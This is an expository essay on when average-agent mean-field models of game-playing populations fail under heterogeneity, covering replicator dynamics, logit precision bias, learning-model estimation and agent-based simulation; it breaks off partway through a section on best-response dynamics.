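# When mean-field approximations fail for heterogeneous populations of game-playing agents, and how agent-based simulation is used instead

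## What an average-agent model of a population leaves out

In a population game, an agent's payoff depends on its own action and on the share of the population taking each action. Drivers choosing a route to work play such a game, because their travel time depends on the route and on how many other drivers chose it. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (Hu, Leung and colleagues, 2020) defines these games as having many agents, with no single agent noticeably affecting any other, and as anonymous, meaning that swapping the labels of two agents changes nothing.

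A model that tracks n agents individually needs n equations, each of which depends on all the others, so it soon becomes impractical as n grows. Theorists therefore use the mean-field approximation from statistical physics, in which each agent responds to population-wide averages and equations for those averages replace the equations for individuals. The simplest version, the average-agent model, gives every agent the population's mean parameter.

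An average-agent model works well when the agents are alike. Many populations are heterogeneous, meaning their members differ in lasting ways and not only through random variation in what each one does. Some people react to small differences in payoff and others hardly at all; some learn faster than others; some will join a protest early and others only once there is a crowd. An average-agent model of such a population can give somewhat inaccurate numbers, and sometimes it predicts the wrong outcome altogether. The usual alternative is agent-based simulation, a computer model that stores each agent with its own parameters, applies each agent's rules step by step and measures what the population does.

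### From one agent's rule to an equation

*Mean Dynamics*, a chapter of the 2024 textbook *Agent-Based Evolutionary Game Dynamics* by Luis Izquierdo, Segismundo Izquierdo and William Sandholm, uses a two-player game with two actions, A and B. If both players choose A, they get 1 each, if both choose B, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing.

Let x be the share of the population playing B. Against a random opponent, B earns 2x on average and A earns 1 − x. The two are equal at x = 1/3, so B is the better action when x is above 1/3 and A is better when x is below it.

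To determine how x changes, the model needs both these payoffs and a rule for how individual agents switch actions. Suppose an agent occasionally gets a chance to revise its action. It looks at another agent picked at random, and if that agent's action has a higher average payoff than its own, it copies the action with a probability equal to the payoff difference divided by 2, the largest difference possible in this game.

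Now count the switches when x is above 1/3. The revising agent plays A with probability 1 − x, looks at a B player with probability x, and then switches with probability (2x − (1 − x))/2, which is (3x − 1)/2. B players never switch, because A players are doing worse. So the share playing B grows at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3x − 1)/2

where one unit of time is the time in which each agent expects one chance to revise. Below 1/3 the switching runs from B to A and the same formula holds, with a negative sign. A population that starts with 30% playing B ends up all A, and one that starts with 40% ends up all B.

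This is a case of the replicator equation, the central equation of evolutionary game theory. For any number of actions it reads

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)

up to a constant that sets the speed. Here xᵢ is the share playing action i, πᵢ is that action's average payoff and π̄ is the average payoff in the whole population, so an action spreads in proportion to how common it already is and how far it beats the average. The same bookkeeping works for other switching rules: add up the agents switching into an action, subtract those switching out, and the result is the rule's mean dynamic.

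Other rules can give very different equations. If the revising agent copies anyone whose latest match had a higher payoff than its own, the mean dynamic in the same game is x(x − 1)(x² − 3x + 1), with a tipping point at about 0.38. A population starting with 35% playing B would go to all B under the first rule and to all A under this one. Under a third rule, the agent tries each action once and chooses between them in proportion to their payoffs. The mean dynamic is then x(1 − x)/6, so B spreads from any starting share above zero. All three rules are sensible and tend to move agents towards better payoffs. How individuals revise their actions therefore matters a lot, even when they are all identical.

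### What the equation assumes

Deriving the mean-field equation from the agents' switching rule relies on three assumptions. There are many agents, so population shares closely match probabilities. Meetings are well mixed, so every agent faces the same population shares. The agents are identical, with the same payoffs and the same switching rule.

Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, gives an elementary proof that uses all of these assumptions. The proof starts with the probability that individual i plays A in a well-mixed population. It then drops the label i, because nothing in the model distinguishes the individuals beforehand, and lets the population grow until, by the law of large numbers, probabilities become shares. Dropping the label would not be valid if agents had lasting differences. Fontanari also notes that the copying probability must be proportional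 to the payoff difference to give the replicator equation, since a nonlinear function of the difference gives another equation.

An average-agent model leaves out finite-size noise, the random variation in population averages that is larger in smaller populations. In *An Introduction to ABED*, a guide to their simulation software, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2018) simulated a Hawk-Dove game, a contest between an aggressive and a passive action. The game's mean dynamic settles at half Hawks, but the simulated share of Hawks kept fluctuating around one half. Its standard deviation was 0.113 with 20 agents, 0.037 with 200 and 0.011 with 2,000, close to the theoretical value of 1/(2√N) for N agents.

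Noise can also change where a population ends up. Izquierdo and colleagues simulated a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 2 and a loss is worth −1. Under the replicator equation, all three actions survive at one third each. In a simulated population of 50 imitators, everyone soon played the same action, because an action can't return once its last player abandons it and nobody is left to copy. With 1,000 agents, all three actions lasted through the run, and over many runs the time until collapse grew roughly exponentially with the number of agents.

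Traulsen and Claussen (2004), in *From individual-based simulations to replicator dynamics*, found something similar in matching pennies, where one side wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In the large-population limit, both sides approached an even split between heads and tails. In small populations where payoffs had only a weak influence, noise pushed them away from the even split and towards everyone making the same choice.

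Uneven interactions cause a different problem, which adding agents may not fix. Sridhar and Kar (2021), in *Mean-Field Approximations for Stochastic Population Processes with Heterogenous Interactions*, study agents that each see a weighted average of the others' actions, with the weights collected in a matrix W. The classical mean-field equation, which treats every agent as seeing the whole population, is still a good approximation when the number of agents N is large and a quantity λ(W) is close to zero. Roughly, λ(W) measures how much of a pattern of differences between agents survives when each agent averages over those it sees. It is zero when everyone sees everyone equally, and small on many dense random networks. Over a fixed period of time, the error of the classical equation is of order λ(W) + 1/√N.

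Their second approximation has a separate set of equations for each agent, and it needs much less. It requires that

θ(W) = √((1/N) Σ w_ij²)

be small, and that no agent carry too much total weight in what the others see. If every agent sees d others equally, θ is 1/√d, so it is enough for agents to have many neighbours, even if the neighbourhoods are entirely local.

Sridhar and Kar tested the classical equation and the per-agent equations on 1,000 agents arranged in a ring, playing the coordination game with payoffs 1 and 2. At the start, 20% played the better action and the rest played the worse one. Each agent saw the nearest tenth of the ring, which makes λ about 0.98 and θ 0.1, so the theory justifies only the per-agent equations. When the 20% were placed at random, the classical equation was still accurate, because nearly every neighbourhood resembled the whole population. When they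 were placed side by side, the classical equation was badly wrong, while the per-agent equations stayed accurate. An agent in the middle of the cluster sees only players of the better action, so its neighbourhood is past the tipping point even though the population as a whole is not.

The assumption of identical agents is the one at issue from here on.

### Why the average agent differs from the average of the agents

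Suppose an agent's behaviour is a function f of a parameter x that varies from agent to agent. The population's average behaviour is the mean of f(x), but an average-agent model computes f at the mean of x. For example, if f(x) = x² and there are two agents, with x = 0 and x = 2, their behaviours are 0 and 4, so the average is 2. The average agent has x = 1, so the model gives 1.

The difference between the average of a curved function and the function of the average is the Jensen gap. For modest differences between agents there is a handy approximation:

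mean of f(x) ≈ f(mean) + ½ f″(mean) × variance

Expanding f around the mean approximates the average of f as f at the mean plus half the variance times the curvature f″. The slope term drops out because deviations above and below the mean cancel. In the example, f″ is 2 and the variance is 1, so the formula gives 1 + 1 = 2, which is exact because f is a square. For other functions, the approximation becomes less accurate as the agents spread over a range where the curvature changes. That happens easily with S-shaped response rules such as logit choice, where spread can raise average behaviour at one point on the curve and lower it at another. If f is a straight line, the average of f equals f at the mean, however much the agents differ.

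Sridhar and Kar make the same comparison in their analysis of networks. To get their error term, they take the switching rates at what each agent sees, subtract the rates at the population average, and average the result over agents. An average-agent model can be wrong in this way because agents differ or because they see different things.

The formula does not depend on the number of agents. A million agents, half at 0 and half at 2, still give 2 on average, while the average agent still gives 1. A large population removes finite-size noise but not heterogeneity. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) show this in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*. They simulated populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners that differed in learning rate, which is how far an agent changes its strategy in response to one round of payoffs. With 10 learners, repeated runs with the same settings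 often ended differently. With 1,000, the outcome was almost certain in advance, but for some payoffs it depended on how widely the learning rates varied.

Heterogeneity can also matter without any curvature, because the population's behavior can depend on which agents are playing which action. In the earlier coordination game, B pays more when half the population plays it. Suppose agents adopt the better action whenever they revise, and half of them revise once a day on average while the other half revise once every ten days. If the A players are all fast revisers, B's share initially rises at 50 percentage points a day. If they are all slow, it initially rises at 5 points a day. A model with an average agent, who revises 0.55 times a day, gives 27.5 points a day in both cases.

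An average-agent model keeps only the aggregate strategy, which is the share of the whole population playing each action. It leaves out the strategy composition, which records which types play which actions. The aggregate strategy is enough if the dynamic is aggregable, meaning that the present aggregate strategy alone determines how it changes next. According to *Distributional stability and deterministic equilibrium selection under heterogeneous evolutionary dynamics* (2018), most of the major dynamics, including the replicator dynamic, are not aggregable when agents differ in their payoffs, and the difference in composition may even carry a population from one equilibrium to another.

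### Keeping the whole distribution

Between the average agent and the individual agents lies the distribution model, a mean-field model that follows the whole joint distribution of types and strategies, still without individuals. It treats the population as a kind of fluid. Place every agent at the point that represents its current strategy, let ρ be the density of agents at each point, and let v be the velocity at which the learning rule moves an agent located there. Then

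∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρv) = 0

This is the continuity equation, which physicists use for fluids and other conserved quantities. The second term is the net flow out of a point. Learning moves agents without creating or destroying any, so the density at a point falls at the rate of this net outflow. The velocity depends on ρ because payoffs depend on what the other agents are doing.

Hu and colleagues derived an equation of this form for a broad class of learning methods. It replaces n coupled equations with one, and in their experiments it described a population of only 1,000 agents well. But their theorem applies to agents that share the same learning method, learning rate and other fixed parameters. The agents may have different strategies, but any two with the same strategy always behave alike. A density over strategies alone therefore does not model heterogeneity in the sense used here.

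The remedy is to add the agent's type as another coordinate. Wolfe and Plotkin do this for the learning rate η. Their equation follows the joint density μ of strategies x and learning rates:

∂μ/∂t + ∇ₓ·(μ η v[μ]) = 0

Here v[μ] is the direction in which a strategy's payoff improves fastest against the current population, and each agent moves along it at a speed set by its own learning rate η. The flow is only over strategies because learning rates are fixed. The density must be joint over strategies and learning rates because the two start out independent in the model but are correlated after one step, since fast learners have moved further.

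Such equations also exist for other kinds of difference. *Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations* (2018) covers agents with different payoff functions and switching rules, possibly with a continuum of types, and gives conditions under which each starting state leads to exactly one path.

Continuity equations for heterogeneous populations can be hard to solve. In *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* (2025), the equation for a population of learners has no analytic solution, so the analysis uses equations for the mean and variance instead. Wolfe and Plotkin solve their equation numerically. They keep one grid of strategies for each learning rate, move the density at every grid point along its payoff gradient, and divide any density that lands between grid points among the four nearest. The results qualitatively match their simulations of individual agents. This method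 is practical with two strategy dimensions and one type dimension, but each additional way in which agents differ multiplies the number of grid points.

### Simulating the agents one by one

An agent-based simulation avoids the distribution altogether. *Introduction to agent-based modeling*, another chapter of the Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm textbook, defines the approach by a direct match between the individuals in the real system and the agents in the model, and lists heterogeneity first among the features that have been hard to treat mathematically. Adding a difference between agents means storing one more number per agent. A simulation of a population game goes roughly like this:

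1. Create N agents. Give each a starting strategy and, if agents are to differ, its own payoffs, learning rate or other parameters.
2. Match the agents, either each against all the others or each against a random sample.
3. Pay each agent according to the game.
4. Pick some agents to revise. Each collects one or more alternative strategies, compares payoffs and chooses by its rule.
5. Record the share playing each strategy, and anything else of interest, such as which types play what.
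6. Return to step 2 until the run ends, then start again with fresh random draws, many times over.

Repeating a simulation matters because a single run can mislead. Izquierdo and colleagues simulated 500 agents playing standard rock-paper-scissors, in which a win adds as much to an agent's payoff as a loss subtracts. In one version, agents compared their average payoffs against the whole population. In the other, they compared their payoffs from a single match. Both versions have the replicator equation as their mean dynamic. After 1,000 units of time, 84 of 100 runs of the first version were still cycling among the three actions, while in 85 of 100 runs of the second, every agent had ended up playing the same action. They attribute this difference to the extra randomness of single matches.

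Simulations have drawbacks too. Each run uses one particular choice of parameters, so a hundred runs with the same outcome do not prove that it must occur with other parameters, and an error in the code can be mistaken for a discovery. An equation is easier to check and often shows why something happens, so it would be useful to know when one can replace the simulated agents.

For identical, well-mixed agents there is a precise answer, which Michel Benaïm and Jörgen Weibull proved in 2003. Start the mean dynamic and the simulated population at the same shares and run both up to a time T. As Sridhar and Kar state the result, the probability that the two ever differ by more than ε in that time is at most

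2|S| · exp(−cNε²)

where |S| is the number of actions and c is a constant that depends on T. For a fixed T, then, a large enough population will almost certainly stay as close to the equation as one likes. Halving the tolerance ε takes about four times as many agents.

The restriction to finite time is serious because the constant c shrinks as T grows, and does so exponentially in Sridhar and Kar's version of the bound. For example, any finite population of the rock-paper-scissors imitators eventually settles on one action, while their equation keeps all three forever. For discrete-time simulations, *Mean Dynamics* adds the condition that only a small fraction of agents revise at each step.

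The theorem assumes identical agents, so none of this justifies an average-agent equation for a mixed population. Sridhar and Kar's result for per-agent equations allows each agent its own revision rate and switching rule. When all agents see each other equally, θ(W) is 1/√N, so the per-agent equations become accurate as the population grows. Grouping the agents by type turns those equations into a distribution model. A large, well-mixed, heterogeneous population therefore closely follows the deterministic path of the distribution model. If the average-agent equation gives a different path, adding agents will not make it accurate.

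## Players who respond to payoffs with different precision

People who face the same payoffs do not all pick the better action equally reliably. Economists usually model this with logit choice, in which a player facing payoffs π₁, …, π_J chooses action j with probability

e^(λπⱼ) / (e^(λπ₁) + … + e^(λπ_J))

Here λ is the player's precision, or how strongly their choice probabilities respond to payoff differences. It is unrelated to the network quantity λ(W) above. A player with λ = 0 chooses at random, and a player with infinite λ always takes the best action.

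With two actions, only the payoff difference Δ matters. The player takes the better action with probability q(λΔ), where

q(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

This is an S-shaped curve that passes through one half at z = 0. A player is less likely to choose the worse action when the payoff difference is larger. With λ = 1, a player chooses the better action 73% of the time when it is worth 1 more than the alternative, and 52% of the time when it is worth 0.1 more.

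The formula can also describe a player who perceives each payoff with some random noise added and takes whichever action looks best. If the noise is independent across actions and follows an extreme-value distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly logit, and a higher λ means less noise.

In a game, the payoffs depend on what everyone does, so payoffs and choices have to fit together. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed the logit equilibrium in 1995, as the main example of what they called quantal response equilibrium. It is a set of population shares x such that

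x = Q(λπ(x))

where Q stands for the logit formula. If the population plays x, then the payoffs at x lead logit choosers to play x again. Logit equilibrium often fits laboratory data better than Nash equilibrium, in which nobody makes mistakes. Experimenters typically estimate one λ from the choices of a whole pool of subjects.

### Why the single precision comes out too low

The meaning of that one λ is unclear if the subjects differ. Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, worked out the answer for games with two actions. Each player μ has a precision λ_μ of their own, and the population is in an equilibrium where x is the average of all the players' logit responses. An analyst who believes the players are identical looks at the payoff difference Δ and the share choosing the better action, and solves for the λ that reproduces them:

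λ_fit = (1/Δ) · q⁻¹(average of q(λ_μΔ))

Golman's theorem is that λ_fit is always below the mean of the players' true precisions, unless they all have the same one.

To prove this, let A be the better action, so that Δ is positive. The curve q is concave to the right of zero, so by Jensen's inequality the average of q(λ_μΔ) is at most q(λ̄Δ), where λ̄ is the mean precision. Since q is increasing, applying q⁻¹ to both sides preserves the inequality, and dividing by Δ gives λ_fit ≤ λ̄. The same bound holds by symmetry if A is the worse action.

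For example, suppose half the players have λ = 1 and half have λ = 9, so the mean is 5. The table gives the share choosing the better action at four payoff differences.

| Payoff difference | Players with λ = 1 | Players with λ = 9 | Whole population | Average agent, λ = 5 | Fitted λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 71.1% | 61.8% | 62.2% | 4.81 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 98.9% | 80.6% | 92.4% | 2.85 |
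| 1 | 73.1% | 99.99% | 86.5% | 99.3% | 1.86 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 100% | 97.6% | 100% | 1.24 |

When the payoff difference is small, q is nearly linear, so the average agent approximates the population well and the fitted λ is close to the true mean. As the difference grows, the fitted λ falls towards the lowest precision in the population. At a difference of 1, players with λ = 9 almost never make mistakes, so nearly all mistakes come from the other half of the population. The population as a whole errs 13.5% of the time, while the average agent errs only 0.7% of the time.

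When the payoff difference Δ is large, a player with precision λ errs with probability of about e^(−λΔ). This probability shrinks fastest for the most precise players, so as Δ grows, the least precise players make nearly all the errors. If they have precision λ_min and make up a share s of the population, the fitted value is about λ_min + ln(1/s)/Δ. Even a small minority can therefore make the fitted value much lower than the mean. With 1% of players at λ = 1 and 99% at λ = 9, the mean is 8.92, but the fitted value is 5.87 at Δ = 1 and 1.46 at Δ = 10.

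The downward bias occurs with any choice curve that, like the logit, bends upwards below zero and downwards above it. Any noise with a single-peaked distribution gives such a curve. The limit for large payoff differences does depend on the curve, and for curves other than the logit it lies between the lowest precision and the geometric mean.

With three or more actions, a single λ generally can't reproduce the population's choices exactly and can only approximate them. Golman computed the equilibrium choices of mixed populations in 8,013 simulated cases and fitted a single λ to each by maximum likelihood. The fitted value was below the true mean in 93% of cases, and on average it was 85% of the true mean. The exceptions arose because a model with the wrong λ also has the wrong equilibrium payoffs, and this error occasionally outweighed the downward bias.

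### Carrying the estimate to another game

The fitted λ depends on the payoffs as well as on the players, so no single correction removes its bias. An estimate of 1.86, fitted to the mixed population at a payoff difference of 1, predicts that 54.6% of players take the better action at a difference of 0.1, where the true figure is 61.8%. The estimate of 4.81, fitted at a difference of 0.1, predicts 99.2% at a difference of 1, where the true figure is 86.5%.

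Golman uses data that Melvin Guyer and Anatol Rapoport published in 1972 on the choices of 214 subjects in a game in which A pays exactly 1 more than B whatever the other player does. Subjects chose A 90% of the time, which gives a fitted λ of ln 9, or about 2.2. If there were really two equally common types, the less precise type would have to choose A at least 80% of the time, even if the other type always chose it, so its precision couldn't be below ln 4, about 1.39. The more precise type's precision would have no upper limit.

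Suppose the two precisions are about 1.39 and 461, which match the data, and all payoffs are divided by 100. The less precise half now chooses almost at random, but the other half still takes A 99% of the time, so the mixed population plays A about 75% of the time. The single λ that fits this new game is about 108. A model that kept λ at 2.2 would predict an almost even split.

Golman shows that for any λ fitted in one game, and any other positive number, some mixed population would yield that λ in the first game and the other number in some second game. It doesn't follow that a given population could have any λ in the second game. Some predictions are also possible without knowing the mix. Smaller stakes lead to more mistakes, so the subjects should play B at least 10% of the time in the scaled-down game.

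### The same players in a coordination game

So far the payoff difference has been fixed. In a coordination game, it depends on how many players choose each action, so players' mistakes change the payoffs. Let x be the share playing A, and let the gain from playing A rather than B be 2x − 1, so that A is better when more than half the population plays it.

The average agent has λ = 5, and the average-agent model comes to rest where x = q(5(2x − 1)). If the population starts above one half, it settles near x = 0.993, with almost everyone coordinated on A. For the true mixture, the condition is

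x = ½ q(2x − 1) + ½ q(9(2x − 1))

and the solution is near 0.828. The less precise players take A only 66% of the time. Their mistakes reduce the gain from A to 0.66, which leads them to make still more mistakes. The players with λ = 9 barely notice, and they take A 99.7% of the time.

A small simulation is enough to find this. It has 1,000 agents, 500 with λ = 1 and 500 with λ = 9, and 60% of them start by playing A. At each step, a randomly picked agent chooses A with probability q(λ(2x − 1)), using its own λ and the current x. After each agent has revised a handful of times, x is close to 0.828, and it then fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.012. A second run with λ = 5 for everyone differs from the first by about 16 percentage points, far more than finite-size noise could explain. Counting the A players separately by type shows where the difference comes from.

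In this case, though, a single equation can replace the simulation. An agent that revises ignores what it was doing before, so if all agents revise equally often,

dx/dt = R(x) − x

where R(x) is the right-hand side of the condition above, the average response of the two types. The present value of x determines everything, and the dynamic is aggregable even though the agents differ.

Near x = ½ the payoff difference is tiny, so the slope of R there is λ̄/2, which depends only on the mean precision. Above x = ½, R bends downwards, so the population can stay coordinated on A only if this slope is greater than 1, which requires a mean precision above 2. The average-agent model with λ = 5 therefore correctly predicts that the population will coordinate, but it overstates how well.

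Using a λ fitted in another game can give a worse prediction than using the true mean λ. Suppose an analyst uses 1.86, estimated from the same players at a fixed payoff difference of 1. Because 1.86 is less than 2, the model's only equilibrium is an even split between A and B, although the actual population coordinates 83% of the time.

### A representative agent that is not a logit chooser

The curve R is what economists call a representative agent, a single imaginary player whose choice probabilities always match those of the whole population. *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents*, also by Golman (2011), proves that such an agent exists for essentially any mixture of noisy players. Its response function is the average of theirs. This agent is hard to describe because a mixture of logit choosers does not itself follow the logit rule.

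The two-action table already shows this. For a logit chooser, the log odds of taking the better action are λΔ, a straight line through zero with slope λ. For the half-and-half population, the slope is 5 at Δ = 0 and approaches 1 for large Δ, so no single λ fits.

A logit player's odds of choosing A over B depend only on the payoffs of A and B, not on what other actions are available. This does not hold for a mixed population. If A has a payoff of 1 and B a payoff of 0, the odds of A against B in the mixed population are 6.43 to 1. Adding an action C with a payoff of 1 lowers those odds to 5.93 to 1. No single λ can reproduce this drop, which happens because the precise players, who almost never chose B, move half their choices from A to C, while the imprecise players also move some of theirs from B.

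Golman also examined what noise a representative agent would need if misperceived payoffs were to explain its choices. Noise that is independent and identically distributed across actions always works with two actions and never works with four or more, unless the players' noise is alike. With three actions it usually fails, although Golman couldn't rule out special cases. The argument for four or more actions uses characteristic functions, which encode a probability distribution as a function. If a player's noise is independent across actions, a certain value of this function for three payoff comparisons must equal the square of its value for one comparison. Averaging over players turns the first quantity into an average of squares, but independent noise for the representative agent would require it to be the square of an average. The two are equal only if the players don't vary.

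The representative agent still shares some testable properties with the players. If every player takes better-paying actions more often than worse-paying ones, so does the representative agent. If every player becomes more likely to take an action when its payoff rises, the representative agent does too. A population that took a worse-paying action more often than a better-paying one would therefore refute the model, however much precision varied among its players. A representative agent for one role in a game may not suit another role, and if row and column players come from different populations, each population needs its own.

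In practice this means fitting a more flexible curve than logit, with at least one more parameter, to data that cover a wide range of payoff differences. If that works, the curve can predict the population's aggregate strategy in equilibrium without simulation. It can't predict the strategy composition, because an average curve doesn't show which players make the mistakes.

### What players believe about one another

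The calculations above assume that each player responds to the true share x. In an experiment, people who play a game only once or a few times have to guess what the others will do, and players of different skill may guess differently.

Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, separated differences in precision from differences in beliefs about other players' precision. In their heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium, each player draws a precision λ from a distribution that everyone knows. In a truncated version, players have correct beliefs about the less precise part of the population but assume that nobody's λ exceeds a certain level, which rises with their own λ. Rogers and his colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists in both cases. They also showed that the cognitive hierarchy model, an older theory in which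 each player assumes that everyone else thinks fewer steps ahead, is a limiting case of the truncated version.

Suppose players in the coordination game have truncated beliefs, meaning that they can't imagine anyone more precise than themselves. Those with λ = 1 believe that everyone has λ = 1. A population like that would split evenly, so they see no gain from A and choose at random. Those with λ = 9 have correct beliefs about the population and play A about 98.8% of the time. The share playing A is about 74%, compared with 83% when everyone knows the true distribution. The mixture of precisions is the same in both cases, so a distribution model has to include beliefs as well as precision to predict the share correctly.

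Rogers and colleagues tested these models in a series of laboratory games. The models fitted about equally well in most games, but in some there was significant evidence both that players differed in precision and that they underestimated others. Golman reports that the heterogeneous model fitted better than a single λ on data pooled across games, where one would expect a single λ to fit poorly.

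Differences in information can produce outcomes that would not occur if all players were the same type. In the sampling model of *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023), each new player observes the actions of a few random opponents and plays the best response to that sample. The main theorem is that a population can be stably miscoordinated, with some players choosing each action, only if sample sizes differ between players.

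For example, suppose two players get 3 each if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise, so A is better when more than 40% of the population plays it. Suppose also that 60% of players observe two opponents and 40% observe the whole population. A player who observes two opponents chooses A if at least one of them plays it, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − x)², where x is the share of the population playing A. When x is one third, this probability is 5/9, and 60% of 5/9 is one third. The players who observe everyone see that x is below 40% and choose B, so x stays at one third. If x rises to 35%, the players who observe two opponents bring it back down, and if it falls to 30%, they bring it back up.

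If all the players observed two opponents, the population would move to A, and if they all observed everyone, it would move from one third to B. The theorem shows that no sample size in between would give the stable mixture. An average-agent model of this population would predict successful coordination, but the players keep failing to coordinate.

### Learning models fitted to pooled data

Most experiments last for many rounds, and subjects change their behaviour as they go. Economists have compared two main accounts of this learning. Under reinforcement learning, players repeat actions that have paid them well. Under belief learning, players use opponents' past actions to predict what they will do, and choose a good response. A reinforcement learner uses only the payoffs it received, whereas a belief learner also considers what the other actions would have paid.

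Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho combined the two in a model called experience-weighted attraction learning. Each action j has an attraction Aⱼ, and after every round t the player updates it:

Aⱼ(t) = [φN(t−1)Aⱼ(t−1) + wⱼ(t)πⱼ(t)] / N(t)

The term πⱼ(t) is the payoff that action j gave, or would have given, in that round. The weight wⱼ(t) is 1 for the action the player took and δ for the others. The parameter φ controls how quickly old experience fades. N(t) = ρN(t−1) + 1 is a running count of experience that fades at its own rate ρ. Choices follow the logit formula, with attractions in place of payoffs. With δ = 0, the payoffs of unchosen actions are ignored, and suitable values of the other parameters give reinforcement learning. With δ = 1 and φ = ρ, the model becomes belief learning. The estimated δ therefore seems to show how people learn.

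Pooled estimation causes problems because it treats all the choices in an experiment as if they came from players with the same parameters. Suppose the half-and-half population faces a fixed payoff difference of 1 in favour of A, and nobody learns. Players with λ = 9 almost never choose B, so anyone who chose B last round almost certainly has λ = 1 and will choose B again with probability 26.9%. Someone who chose A last round will choose B with probability 11.4%. Players in the pooled data therefore seem to repeat their previous choices.

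Reinforcement learning easily explains this pattern, since choosing an action that yields a positive payoff makes the player more likely to choose it again. Belief learning can't explain it, because with common parameters, two players who have met the same opponents must have the same choice probabilities. The pooled data would therefore seem to favour reinforcement, even though the pattern is caused by a lasting difference between players.

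Wilcox (2006), in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias*, showed that this problem can be severe. When players differ in their parameters, pooled estimation tends to favour reinforcement learning over belief learning, both when researchers compare the fit of separate models and when they estimate the weight of each kind of learning in a hybrid model such as Camerer and Ho's.

This casts some doubt on earlier comparisons of learning models. In *Estimating learning models from experimental data*, Cabrales and García-Fontes (2000) summarised the evidence to date as showing that reinforcement models fitted considerably better than fictitious play, a simple form of belief learning. Part of that advantage may have come from pooling the players, in the comparisons that did so. In *Learning and Equilibrium*, a survey of learning theory, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) gave Wilcox's result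 as one reason for saying little about the experimental literature. They also cited Timothy Salmon's 2001 finding that experimental data have little power to distinguish learning models.

### Estimating each player, or the distribution

Estimating each player's parameters separately avoids the pooling bias but requires a great deal of data from each person. Ho, Xin Wang and Camerer did this in 2008 with a version of experience-weighted attraction, and found that players fell into two groups, neither of which matched pure reinforcement or pure belief learning.

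Cabrales and García-Fontes tested how well each player's parameters can be recovered from its choices alone. They simulated 14 players, seven in each role, with random matching every round. Each player had its own memory, precision and weight on unchosen actions. In one of their games, a coordination game, the first player's true precision was 0.5. After 30 rounds, a typical length for an experiment, the average estimate over 200 repetitions was 0.89, and the maximum-likelihood procedure failed to find an answer in 65 of them. Samples of 50 and 100 rounds were not much better, and the estimates began to look reasonable only at about 500. After 1,000 rounds, the average estimate was 0.50 and the procedure always succeeded.

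These short samples bias the estimated precision upwards, the opposite direction to Golman's bias, but Cabrales and García-Fontes trace this one to Jensen's inequality too. Suppose a player chooses T times between two actions whose payoffs differ by Δ, and takes the better one K times. The estimated precision is ln(K/(T − K))/Δ, or zero if that is negative. This estimate curves upwards as K increases, so a lucky run raises it by more than an unlucky run lowers it. If the player makes no mistakes, the estimate is infinite.

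More rounds may not help either. If players never forget, their play in a coordination game can settle permanently on one equilibrium, and later rounds will contain little information about how they reached it. A player with low precision who happened to settle early looks like a player with high precision. The only solution is to run more sessions and see how often each equilibrium occurs.

This is one reason why Cabrales and García-Fontes prefer random-parameter estimation. They assume that players' parameters come from a common distribution and estimate its shape, rather than each player's parameters. In their test, one learning parameter varied between players according to a beta distribution with both shape parameters equal to 2, and the others were the same for everyone. Across repeated sets of ten 30-round sessions, the estimates of the two shape parameters averaged 2.01 and 2.02.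 Estimates from any single set were much less reliable, with typical errors of 0.52 and 0.30, and 62 of the 200 repetitions failed to converge.

They had also assumed the right family of distributions, which nobody could be sure of in a real experiment. They warn that even a mildly wrong choice can cause serious bias. Wilcox, however, found that random-parameter estimators greatly reduce the bias from pooling even when they assume the wrong distribution. Both findings can hold, since assuming a wrong distribution may still be far better than pooling.

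A hierarchical model estimates the population distribution and each player's parameters together, so a player with few informative choices gets an estimate close to those for the rest of the population. In *Application*, a chapter on experience-weighted attraction in an online textbook, James Bland recommends such a model as a fairly straightforward remedy for Wilcox's bias.

All of these methods are limited by the information in the experimental data. Ichimura and Bracht (2001), in *Estimation of Learning Models on Experimental Game Data*, studied experience-weighted attraction in matching pennies and found that λ and δ are hard to separate. The likelihood hardly changes as long as the product λδ stays the same, so an estimate of λ that is too high tends to come with an estimate of δ that is too low. They therefore estimated λδ directly. They also point out that some parameters describe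 what players bring to the first round, and that the effect of these parameters fades as play goes on. Extra rounds add almost no information about them, so estimating them takes more players.

Adding players helps only if they play reasonably independently. Cabrales and García-Fontes note that ten sessions of 14 players are more useful than one session of 140, because everyone in a session reacts to the same history.

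The payoffs also affect whether data can reveal differences in precision. If each player in the half-and-half population chooses once, at a payoff difference of 1, the data are indistinguishable from those of identical players with λ = 1.86. Repeated choices by the same players would reveal the mixture, but not how precise the more precise half is. Over 30 rounds at that difference, a player with λ = 9 has a 99.6% chance of making no mistakes, so they would almost always look the same as a player with λ = 20. At a difference of 0.1, these two players would take the better action 71% and 88% of the time respectively, and 30 rounds would begin to tell them apart.

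## Players with lasting differences in preference

Players with different precision can agree on which action is better and differ only in how reliably they take it. People also differ in what they want. One commuter prefers to drive and another prefers to read on the train, and both will probably have the same preferences next year. Suppose players make no mistakes when they revise, but the best action varies between players. How quickly each player acts on their preference then determines whether one equation for the aggregate strategy is enough.

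### When everyone switches at the same rate

The simplest rule for such players is the best response dynamic, which Itzhak Gilboa and Akihiko Matsui introduced in 1991 for identical agents. Each player occasionally gets a chance to revise and switches to the action with the highest current payoff. In *Evolution in Bayesian Games I*, Ely and Sandholm (2004) gave players different payoff functions but the same revision rate, so a player who would gain a lot from switching does so no sooner than one who would gain a little.

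Take two actions, and let xᵢ be the share of type i playing A. Let bᵢ(x) be 1 if A is the best action for type i when a share x of the whole population plays it, and 0 if B is. With time measured so that each player expects one chance to revise per unit,

dxᵢ/dt = bᵢ(x) − xᵢ

The average of the xᵢ, weighted by the size of each type, is x itself. Averaging both sides gives

dx/dt = b(x) − x

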